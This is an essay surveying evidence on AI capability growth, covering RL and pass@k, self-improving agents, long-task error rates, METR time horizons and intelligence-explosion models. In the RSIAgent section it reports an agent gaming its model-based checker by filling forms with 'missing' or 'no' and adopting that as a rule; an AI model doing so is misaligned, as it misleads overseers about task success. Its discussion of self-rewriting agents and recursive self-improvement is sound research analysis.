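Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises its chance to 50% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 30% while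 pass@256 falls to 60%.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that models trained for longer, with a method called ProRL, stayed ahead of the original models even when both had many attempts.

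Both results can be right. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. They also prove that shifting probability among strategies the model already has can raise or lower its score over many attempts, so a higher pass@1024 does not prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

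They looked for new strategies directly by comparing 16 answers per question from before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a strategy the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

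Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much has to change for a model to improve. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of a smaller Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised pass@1 to 18.4%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised it to 13.2%.

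This suggests that the original model already had most of the skills it needed but used them badly at a few points. Still, each borrowed token influences everything written after it, so 4% of the tokens may contain much more than 4% of what the model learned. Sharpening the original model's preferences didn't help consistently on these problems. The comparison may understate how well sharpening can work, though, because its answers often hit the length limit or became repetitive, and 22% never reached a conclusion.

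The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning apparently made some correct solutions rarer, and the hybrid could still produce them because the original model wrote most of each answer.

The effects of training are easier to see in chess, because Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability the model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. These two effects partly cancel, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 kept rising.

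A little outside help can matter more than further training. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version in which a teacher model supplied worked solutions to about 20 problems per round, chosen from the edge of what the student could solve in 256 attempts. Across five models and three rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points with the teacher's help and fell by 0.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. This fits the arithmetic of rewards, because a worked solution, unlike a failing grade, is informative at every step. But the gain came from adding a teacher, so it doesn't support relying on checks alone.

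The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so in a sense it can already solve anything, but for practical purposes a rise from one success in a million attempts to one in two is a new ability. The obstacle in practice is that training can't reward an answer the model never produces. An answer with a one-in-a-million probability has about one chance in 60,000 of appearing in a group of 16 attempts.

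AlphaZero overcame this obstacle in Hex, going from random moves to perfect play without a teacher. But its opponents improved along with it, so it always had games it could win about half the time. Shen and colleagues say that starting from nothing isn't yet practical for language models, which have far more possible answers and would almost never earn a reward. A model that starts from human text and works on gradually harder problems may get further than the short experiments suggest, if people or the model itself can keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

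### Agents that rewrite their code or their notes

An agent can also use test results to improve the software around a model whose parameters stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on software repair tasks from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of rewriting its own code. Its developers report that the run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 in fees for the underlying models, or roughly $700 per percentage point.

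*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves its notes by practicing in unfamiliar software before attempting a task there. One model proposes exercises, another carries them out and records what it learns, and a third inspects the results and decides whether each exercise succeeded. The agent first tries a range of exercises in parallel, then works through harder ones in sequence. It stops when the model that proposes exercises predicts little further benefit from them. The agent then attempts the real task without changing its notes.

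| Benchmark | Fully completed without practice | With practice | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (82 tasks) | 37.8% | 42.7% | 72.0 to 79.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam (67 tasks) | 49.3% | 50.7% | 83.8 to 84.8 |

These percentages mean four more completed tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and one more on Agents' Last Exam. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the agent's partial scores beat those reported for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, although the agent uses only openly available models. But on Agents' Last Exam the agent was already ahead before any practice, so that lead came from the way the models work together. The agent also sees the real task while it chooses its exercises, so its practice is more like preparing for a known exam than learning the software in general.

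Progress on individual tasks came in jumps. Zhu and colleagues followed three OSWorld tasks through eight steps of practice, after which the scores had reached 100%, 80% and 100%. They explain that the agent's notes can grow for several steps without any effect, until the agent learns how to get past the one obstacle holding it back. A flat stretch in the scores is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped learning.

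In another experiment, the agent improved 40 computer games that other models had written. Without using any earlier experience, it raised the quality score of the weakest set of games by 14.2 points, from 30.6 to 44.7, but that of the strongest set by only 5.1, from 52.8 to 57.8, which is consistent with diminishing returns. Using the experience it had collected added another 4.0 points for the weakest set and only slightly less, 3.4, for the strongest.

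Some kinds of practice can make an agent worse. In a comparison on four tasks, an agent averaged 74.5% after a broad stage of practice and a stage of hard exercises, 65.5% after the broad stage alone and 56.5% after the hard exercises alone. On two of the tasks, it did worse after the hard exercises alone than with no practice.

The main weakness is that a model, not a test suite, decides whether an exercise succeeded. Zhu and colleagues examined runs in which the agent had to fill in forms but lacked some of the information. It learned to treat "missing" as a valid answer, or to enter "no" when it lacked the answer. The checking model accepted this, the agent wrote it down as a rule, and in later attempts it followed the rule without looking for the missing facts. None of the exercises required the agent to ask for information it didn't have, so further practice gave it no reason to change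 the rule.

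## Can small gains in accuracy bring large gains in ability?

Loss measures one prediction at a time, while most useful work takes many steps. On a long task, halving a small error rate per step can double the amount of work an agent finishes before it fails. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown about tenfold each year. But that figure comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, and it is based on the length at which systems succeed half the time.

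### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find the longest task it completes with probability $s$, set $p^n = s$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance |
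|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps to the task length it can complete at even odds, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 6,200, even though the gain in accuracy is only 0.09 percentage points instead of nine. When the error rate $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is small, the length at even odds is about $0.69/\varepsilon$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An agent can also complete longer tasks by correcting its own mistakes. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, it can complete tasks as long as an agent that is right on 99.9% of steps can.

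This doesn't reduce the compute needed to lower the error rate. If the error rate falls with compute as fast as excess loss does in the corrected Chinchilla fit, with an exponent of 0.178, then the length of the tasks an agent can complete grows as the 0.178th power of compute. Ten times the compute makes that length only 1.5 times as great, and each added unit of compute still adds fewer steps than the one before.

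### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests with short questions can make progress look slower than it is. They also measured how long language models can follow a plan without a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

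The researchers tested models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The best, Qwen3-32B, still had less than an even chance of being right after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to even. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than small ones. The gains from size didn't seem to shrink, but the researchers had at most four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

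Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the model sees. When the record was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, but larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the record contained mistakes, accuracy dropped further, and using a larger model did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most probable way, which may mean making another mistake when the text is already full of them.

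Self-conditioning means that errors aren't independent. The lengths in this experiment are shorter because accuracy falls as the record grows, even when the record is correct. Self-conditioning doesn't shorten them, because a run counts as failed at its first mistake. It matters more in tasks where an agent could recover from a mistake, since it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues examined failures that other researchers had annotated in three more realistic tests of agents, and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning.

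Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Here is the largest number of additions that four leading models of 2025 got right at least 80% of the time, with the accuracy per step that the formula implies:

| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
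|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

The top and bottom models in the table differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini. The exact lengths are uncertain because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per model. They also point out that doing well at this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because these offer many possible actions and often have more than one correct plan.

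### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of more realistic tasks by how long they take people. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve to each model's success rates. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time at which a model's curve crosses 50%. At the time, METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, as one would expect from the formula.

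The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
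| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week |

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about 10 times a year, up from 3 times before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months according to Faisal, still about 10 times a year.

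Falling loss alone can't explain growth this fast. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an exponent of 0.178 implies that agents can complete tasks only 1.6 times as long after a year. Either errors on individual steps have fallen much faster than loss, or agents have become better at repairing them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably contributed to both.

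The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

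Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of any apparent acceleration could come from models passing through this range, where difficulty barely rises with task length.

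Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score all of the tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Because few penalize mistakes, the tasks are also a poor test of the formula, which assumes that a single mistake causes failure.

In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked beyond checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long time horizons on checkable tasks therefore don't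 imply equally long ones on tasks where success depends on judgment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four per model. Epoch AI combines them because it found leading models hard to compare on any single benchmark once their scores neared the maximum. The best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the rate at 14 points a year. The rate on OpenAI's internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

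Anthropic's progress may have sped up more. METR estimates that the company's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. But METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

A steady rise in the index still means diminishing returns to compute. If the index rises 14 points a year while training compute grows fivefold, each further 14 points takes five times as much compute as the last 14, even with better algorithms. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, a measure of task length. By that rule, 14 points a year multiply the horizon by about seven, so a linear rise in the index means exponential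 growth in the horizon.

### Reliability and real work

A system that fails half the time is of little use if nobody can easily check its results. According to the formula, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% should shorten the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of 3.1. The actual drop can be larger. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's initial figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a factor of 5.5. Raising the requirement from 50% to 99% gives a factor of 69 under the formula, so an agent that completes 69-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on one-hour tasks.

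OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents made errors at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would become 21%. The actual rate of 35% suggests that length matters less than this formula implies and the type of task matters more. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

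When success depends mostly on the type of task, a time horizon can be misleading. An agent that always completes 49% of task types, however long the tasks are, and never completes the others has a 50% horizon of zero. If it learns another 2% of types, its horizon becomes infinite. Real agents aren't this extreme, but the example shows how a modest gain can greatly lengthen the horizon without making the agent better at long tasks in particular.

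Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Some of the gap arises because an expert in a particular field can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses as its standard. According to the Russian article, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, OpenAI's success rates understate the agents' progress.

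Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What the gains cost

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. But the price of a given level of ability is falling. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Spending can rise while prices fall because researchers run more agents and run them for longer.

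On a single hard problem, agents can reach diminishing returns sooner than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, which would buy about 4% at the human rate. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people became the better value at some budget no higher than $3,300, though newer models may do better.

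### When the world is unpredictable

The long-task formula also implies a limit on task length when some errors are unavoidable. Suppose 1% of steps fail because of chance events that nobody can foresee, and the agent makes avoidable mistakes on another 1%. It then has an even chance of completing a 34-step task. Halving the avoidable errors extends this to 46 steps, and removing them all extends it to the limit of 69. The agent can exceed this limit only if the task lets it wait, try again or prepare for several outcomes.

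In some systems, a large gain in accuracy brings only a small gain in ability, the reverse of what happens in a long task. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements makes the forecast useful for two more days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate add about 20 days.

### How the choice of measure decides

If any mistake causes failure, an agent that is 99% accurate per step completes a 693-step task 0.1% of the time. Cutting its error rate to a tenth raises this to 50%, a second such cut raises it to 93%, and a third raises it to 99.3%. The first two cuts make a large difference on this task, and the third makes a small one. Each cut adds less to the agent's accuracy per step than the one before, but more to the length of task it can finish.

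Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale, where every degree is the same difference in temperature. Without equal units, benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Which of two models finishes a given task more often doesn't depend on the scale used to measure ability, and neither does the compute needed to finish that task half the time. Other claims about gains in ability require saying what the extra ability is worth. If task length grows as the 0.178th power of compute, returns per unit of compute shrink unless the value of a task rises at least as fast as the 5.6th power of its length. Few kinds of work are likely to gain value that fast from length alone, though value can rise very steeply in a contest where, as Branwen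 stresses, a small advantage decides the winner.

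## Do the gains compound when AI improves AI research?

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement adds to the labor available for finding the next one. Progress can then accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the supply of AI labor grows faster than the work required for each one.

### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones proposed a standard equation for technological progress in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that each unit of compute produces, and let $E$ be research effort. Efficiency then grows at the proportional rate

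$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.6$, ten times as many researchers make progress only four times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, a team of constant size takes 41% longer over each doubling of efficiency than over the one before.

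Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so $E$ rises in step with $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth speeds up only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Here are three cases, all with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Research effort | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
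|---|---|---|
| Rises with efficiency, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| Rises with efficiency, $\lambda = 0.35$ | 11% longer | 8.3 years |
| Constant | 41% longer | 37 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the AI workforce makes research 1.52 times as fast, which more than makes up for ideas being 1.41 times as hard to find. With $\lambda = 0.35$, it makes research only 1.27 times as fast, which is not enough. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises in every row, but the rows differ in whether optimization power keeps up.

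Over ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, having AI researchers at all matters more than whether their progress is accelerating. If the equation held forever, efficiency with $\lambda = 0.6$ would become infinite after about 7.5 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since something will stop the equation from fitting first.

He also points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence. The explosion comes from adding copies of the same researcher, so he regards it as something of a lower bound on what AI could do if it also worked on becoming smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two separately. Greater efficiency gives more AI labor per unit of compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In the model, research tasks are complements, meaning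 that more of one can't fully replace another. The tasks left to humans therefore limit how much efficiency alone can speed up research, as in Amdahl's law.

### Are the returns high enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces the condition to one number, $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, $r = \lambda/\beta$, so progress accelerates if $r$ is greater than 1. To estimate it, researchers compare the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Forethought collected these central estimates from Epoch AI:

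| Field | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. It raises the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4 to account for improvements made after training and for new capabilities, which efficiency figures leave out. But compute grew throughout the period these estimates cover, and it would not grow in an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either speed up or slow down.

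Progress that slows down can still be fast for a while. At $r = 0.7$, if the first doubling takes a month, efficiency grows about thirtyfold in the first year. In Forethought's calculation, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% for the same $r$ in the table of three cases, because Forethought ignores duplicated work. So $r$ determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly.

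*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates of $r$ by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If $r$ stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

These estimates depend heavily on how much of the progress we attribute to compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and their compute triples. If we attribute all the progress to the researchers, $r$ is $\ln 3/\ln 2$, or about 1.6, which implies acceleration. If labor and compute matter equally, total research effort grows by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, each year, and $r$ is about 1.2. But with compute fixed, doubling the labor raises total effort by a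 factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the value that matters for a software explosion is about 0.6, which implies a slowdown.

### Can labor replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI developers can replace compute with labor. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute. Below 1, research effort reaches a limit set by compute, however much labor there is. The middle column below is for a developer whose research gives labor and compute equal weight, and the last column restates Whitfill and Wu's conditions in terms of $\lambda$ and $\beta$:

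| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 100 times the labor and the same compute | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | $\lambda > \beta$ |
| 1 | 10 times | $\lambda/2 > \beta$ |
| 0.5 | 2 times | $\beta < 0$ |
| 0 | No increase | $\beta < 0$ |

A negative $\beta$ would mean that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

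Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used far more compute per researcher, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could afford at close to full scale, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

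The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

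Forethought argues that AI researchers could rely on small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That shows developers can predict how a known method will scale. Finding a new method with small experiments is harder if the best ones can look unremarkable at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

### Is progress already self-sustaining?

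Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026 partly to answer this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model gains 6.5 points when its compute, or its efficiency in using compute, grows by a factor of about 2.7. The value of $r$ is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown roughly threefold a year. Progress is then self-sustaining if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort.

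They estimate that each point has added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even that is less than the roughly tenfold gain needed to meet their condition.

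The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on setting $r$ to 1. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms as a whole are improving tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs are still tripling, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the paper's estimate of 9%. But research inputs may now be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower $r$ and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

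Cunningham's team expects each ECI point to add more to research effort as AI improves, but warns that any acceleration could be temporary. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI speeds up only work with this kind of limit, progress slows again once the easy gains are gone.

### Bringing in the theory of learning

None of these models explains why ideas get harder to find. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to connect growth models to limits from physics and learning theory. They start from the standard result that capability $I$ becomes infinite in a finite time if it always grows at a rate of at least $aI^p$, with $a$ positive and $p$ greater than 1. Capability stays finite at every finite time if its growth rate never exceeds $aI^p$ with $p$ at most 1.

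The limits on learning come in through their definition of capability,

$$I = \text{constant} - \sum_{\tau} w_\tau \log\frac{L_\tau}{L_\tau^{\star}},$$

where $L_\tau$ is the loss on task $\tau$, $L_\tau^{\star}$ is its irreducible loss, and $w_\tau$ is the task's weight. This turns the floor on loss into a ceiling on capability. If an agent's loss on the only task is twice the floor today, its capability can rise by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and no further. Capability therefore can't become infinite, with any amount of compute, and the condition with $p$ above 1 can hold only for a while. The definition settles the question before the model says anything about how AI research works.

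Jafari and colleagues also propose that companies estimate $p$ from their own records. The estimate depends on the scale used to measure capability, although they claim it doesn't. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially from 1 has $p = 1$. Adding 10 to every value doesn't change the process, but it raises the estimate of $p$ at the start to 11. Their scale sets capability to zero on a reference date, so the estimate depends on which date a company picks.

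Learning theory can enter a growth model more usefully through the supply of data. Measure an agent's ability by $S$, the reciprocal of its excess error. With noisy labels, the worst-case PAC bound requires about $dS^2$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If the agent collects examples at a rate of $kS^q$, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{k}{2d}\,S^{q-2}.$$

Progress accelerates only if $q$ is greater than 2, which means that an agent that becomes twice as accurate must collect data more than four times as fast. Without noise, more than twice as fast is enough. These are worst cases for a fixed hypothesis class, and an agent that finds a better inductive bias can need less data. But the calculation shows how to work out the required speedup from a known learning curve.

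### The time each experiment takes

Some data arrive slowly no matter how intelligent the agent is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligence helps the agent choose what to test but doesn't shorten the tests.

Suppose only 1% of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. An agent that spots the best one 10% of the time, and otherwise guesses at random, picks a useful hypothesis in 10.9% of its tests. A perfect chooser picks one every time, so it progresses 9.2 times as fast. If useful hypotheses were even rarer, this advantage could rise to at most 10 times. Longer tests slow even a perfect chooser. In the simulations, it needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took 100.

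Luuk assumes this floor instead of deriving it. A real agent could run many tests at once or design shorter ones. He accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much these delays would slow progress.

Suppose each generation of AI doubles efficiency, and the first takes three months of research plus three months of training. If each generation halves the research time for the next but leaves the training time unchanged, ten generations take 36 months. They would take 60 months with no speed-up, and 12 if training time halved as well. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero.

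Forethought replies that developers can choose to make training shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute for the new model. The length of training runs is therefore not a fixed barrier, but a developer who wants faster generations has to accept a smaller gain from each.

Progress can also keep accelerating without becoming infinite in a finite time. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, each is quicker than the last, but the total time still grows without limit. Ord gives equations that behave roughly like this. The usual models leave out this case because they assume that growth depends on a fixed power of $A$.

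### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already speeds up research but expects friction to prevent a rapid takeoff. One reason he gives is that agents do best at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test data, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He also thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance.

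He also doubts that developers can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four, but few people could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Both are reasons to expect a low $\lambda$ in the growth equation. With $\lambda = 0.35$, a hundred times as many agents make progress only five times as fast. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get compute, though he considers this a minor source of friction.

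If agents can choose worthwhile tasks themselves, the number of tasks people can think of is no longer a limit. There is little published evidence that they can. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, people still audit the results, and they identify choosing research directions as a remaining bottleneck. They also caution that outsiders see only what the leading companies publish.

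Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, but what that implies depends on how progress is measured. If software efficiency grows linearly, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, a far sharper slowdown than the 11% in the earlier example. The best ECI score already rises linearly, so by that measure he is predicting that the current trend will continue.

### Can money buy enough data?

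Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, disagree about how much this matters.

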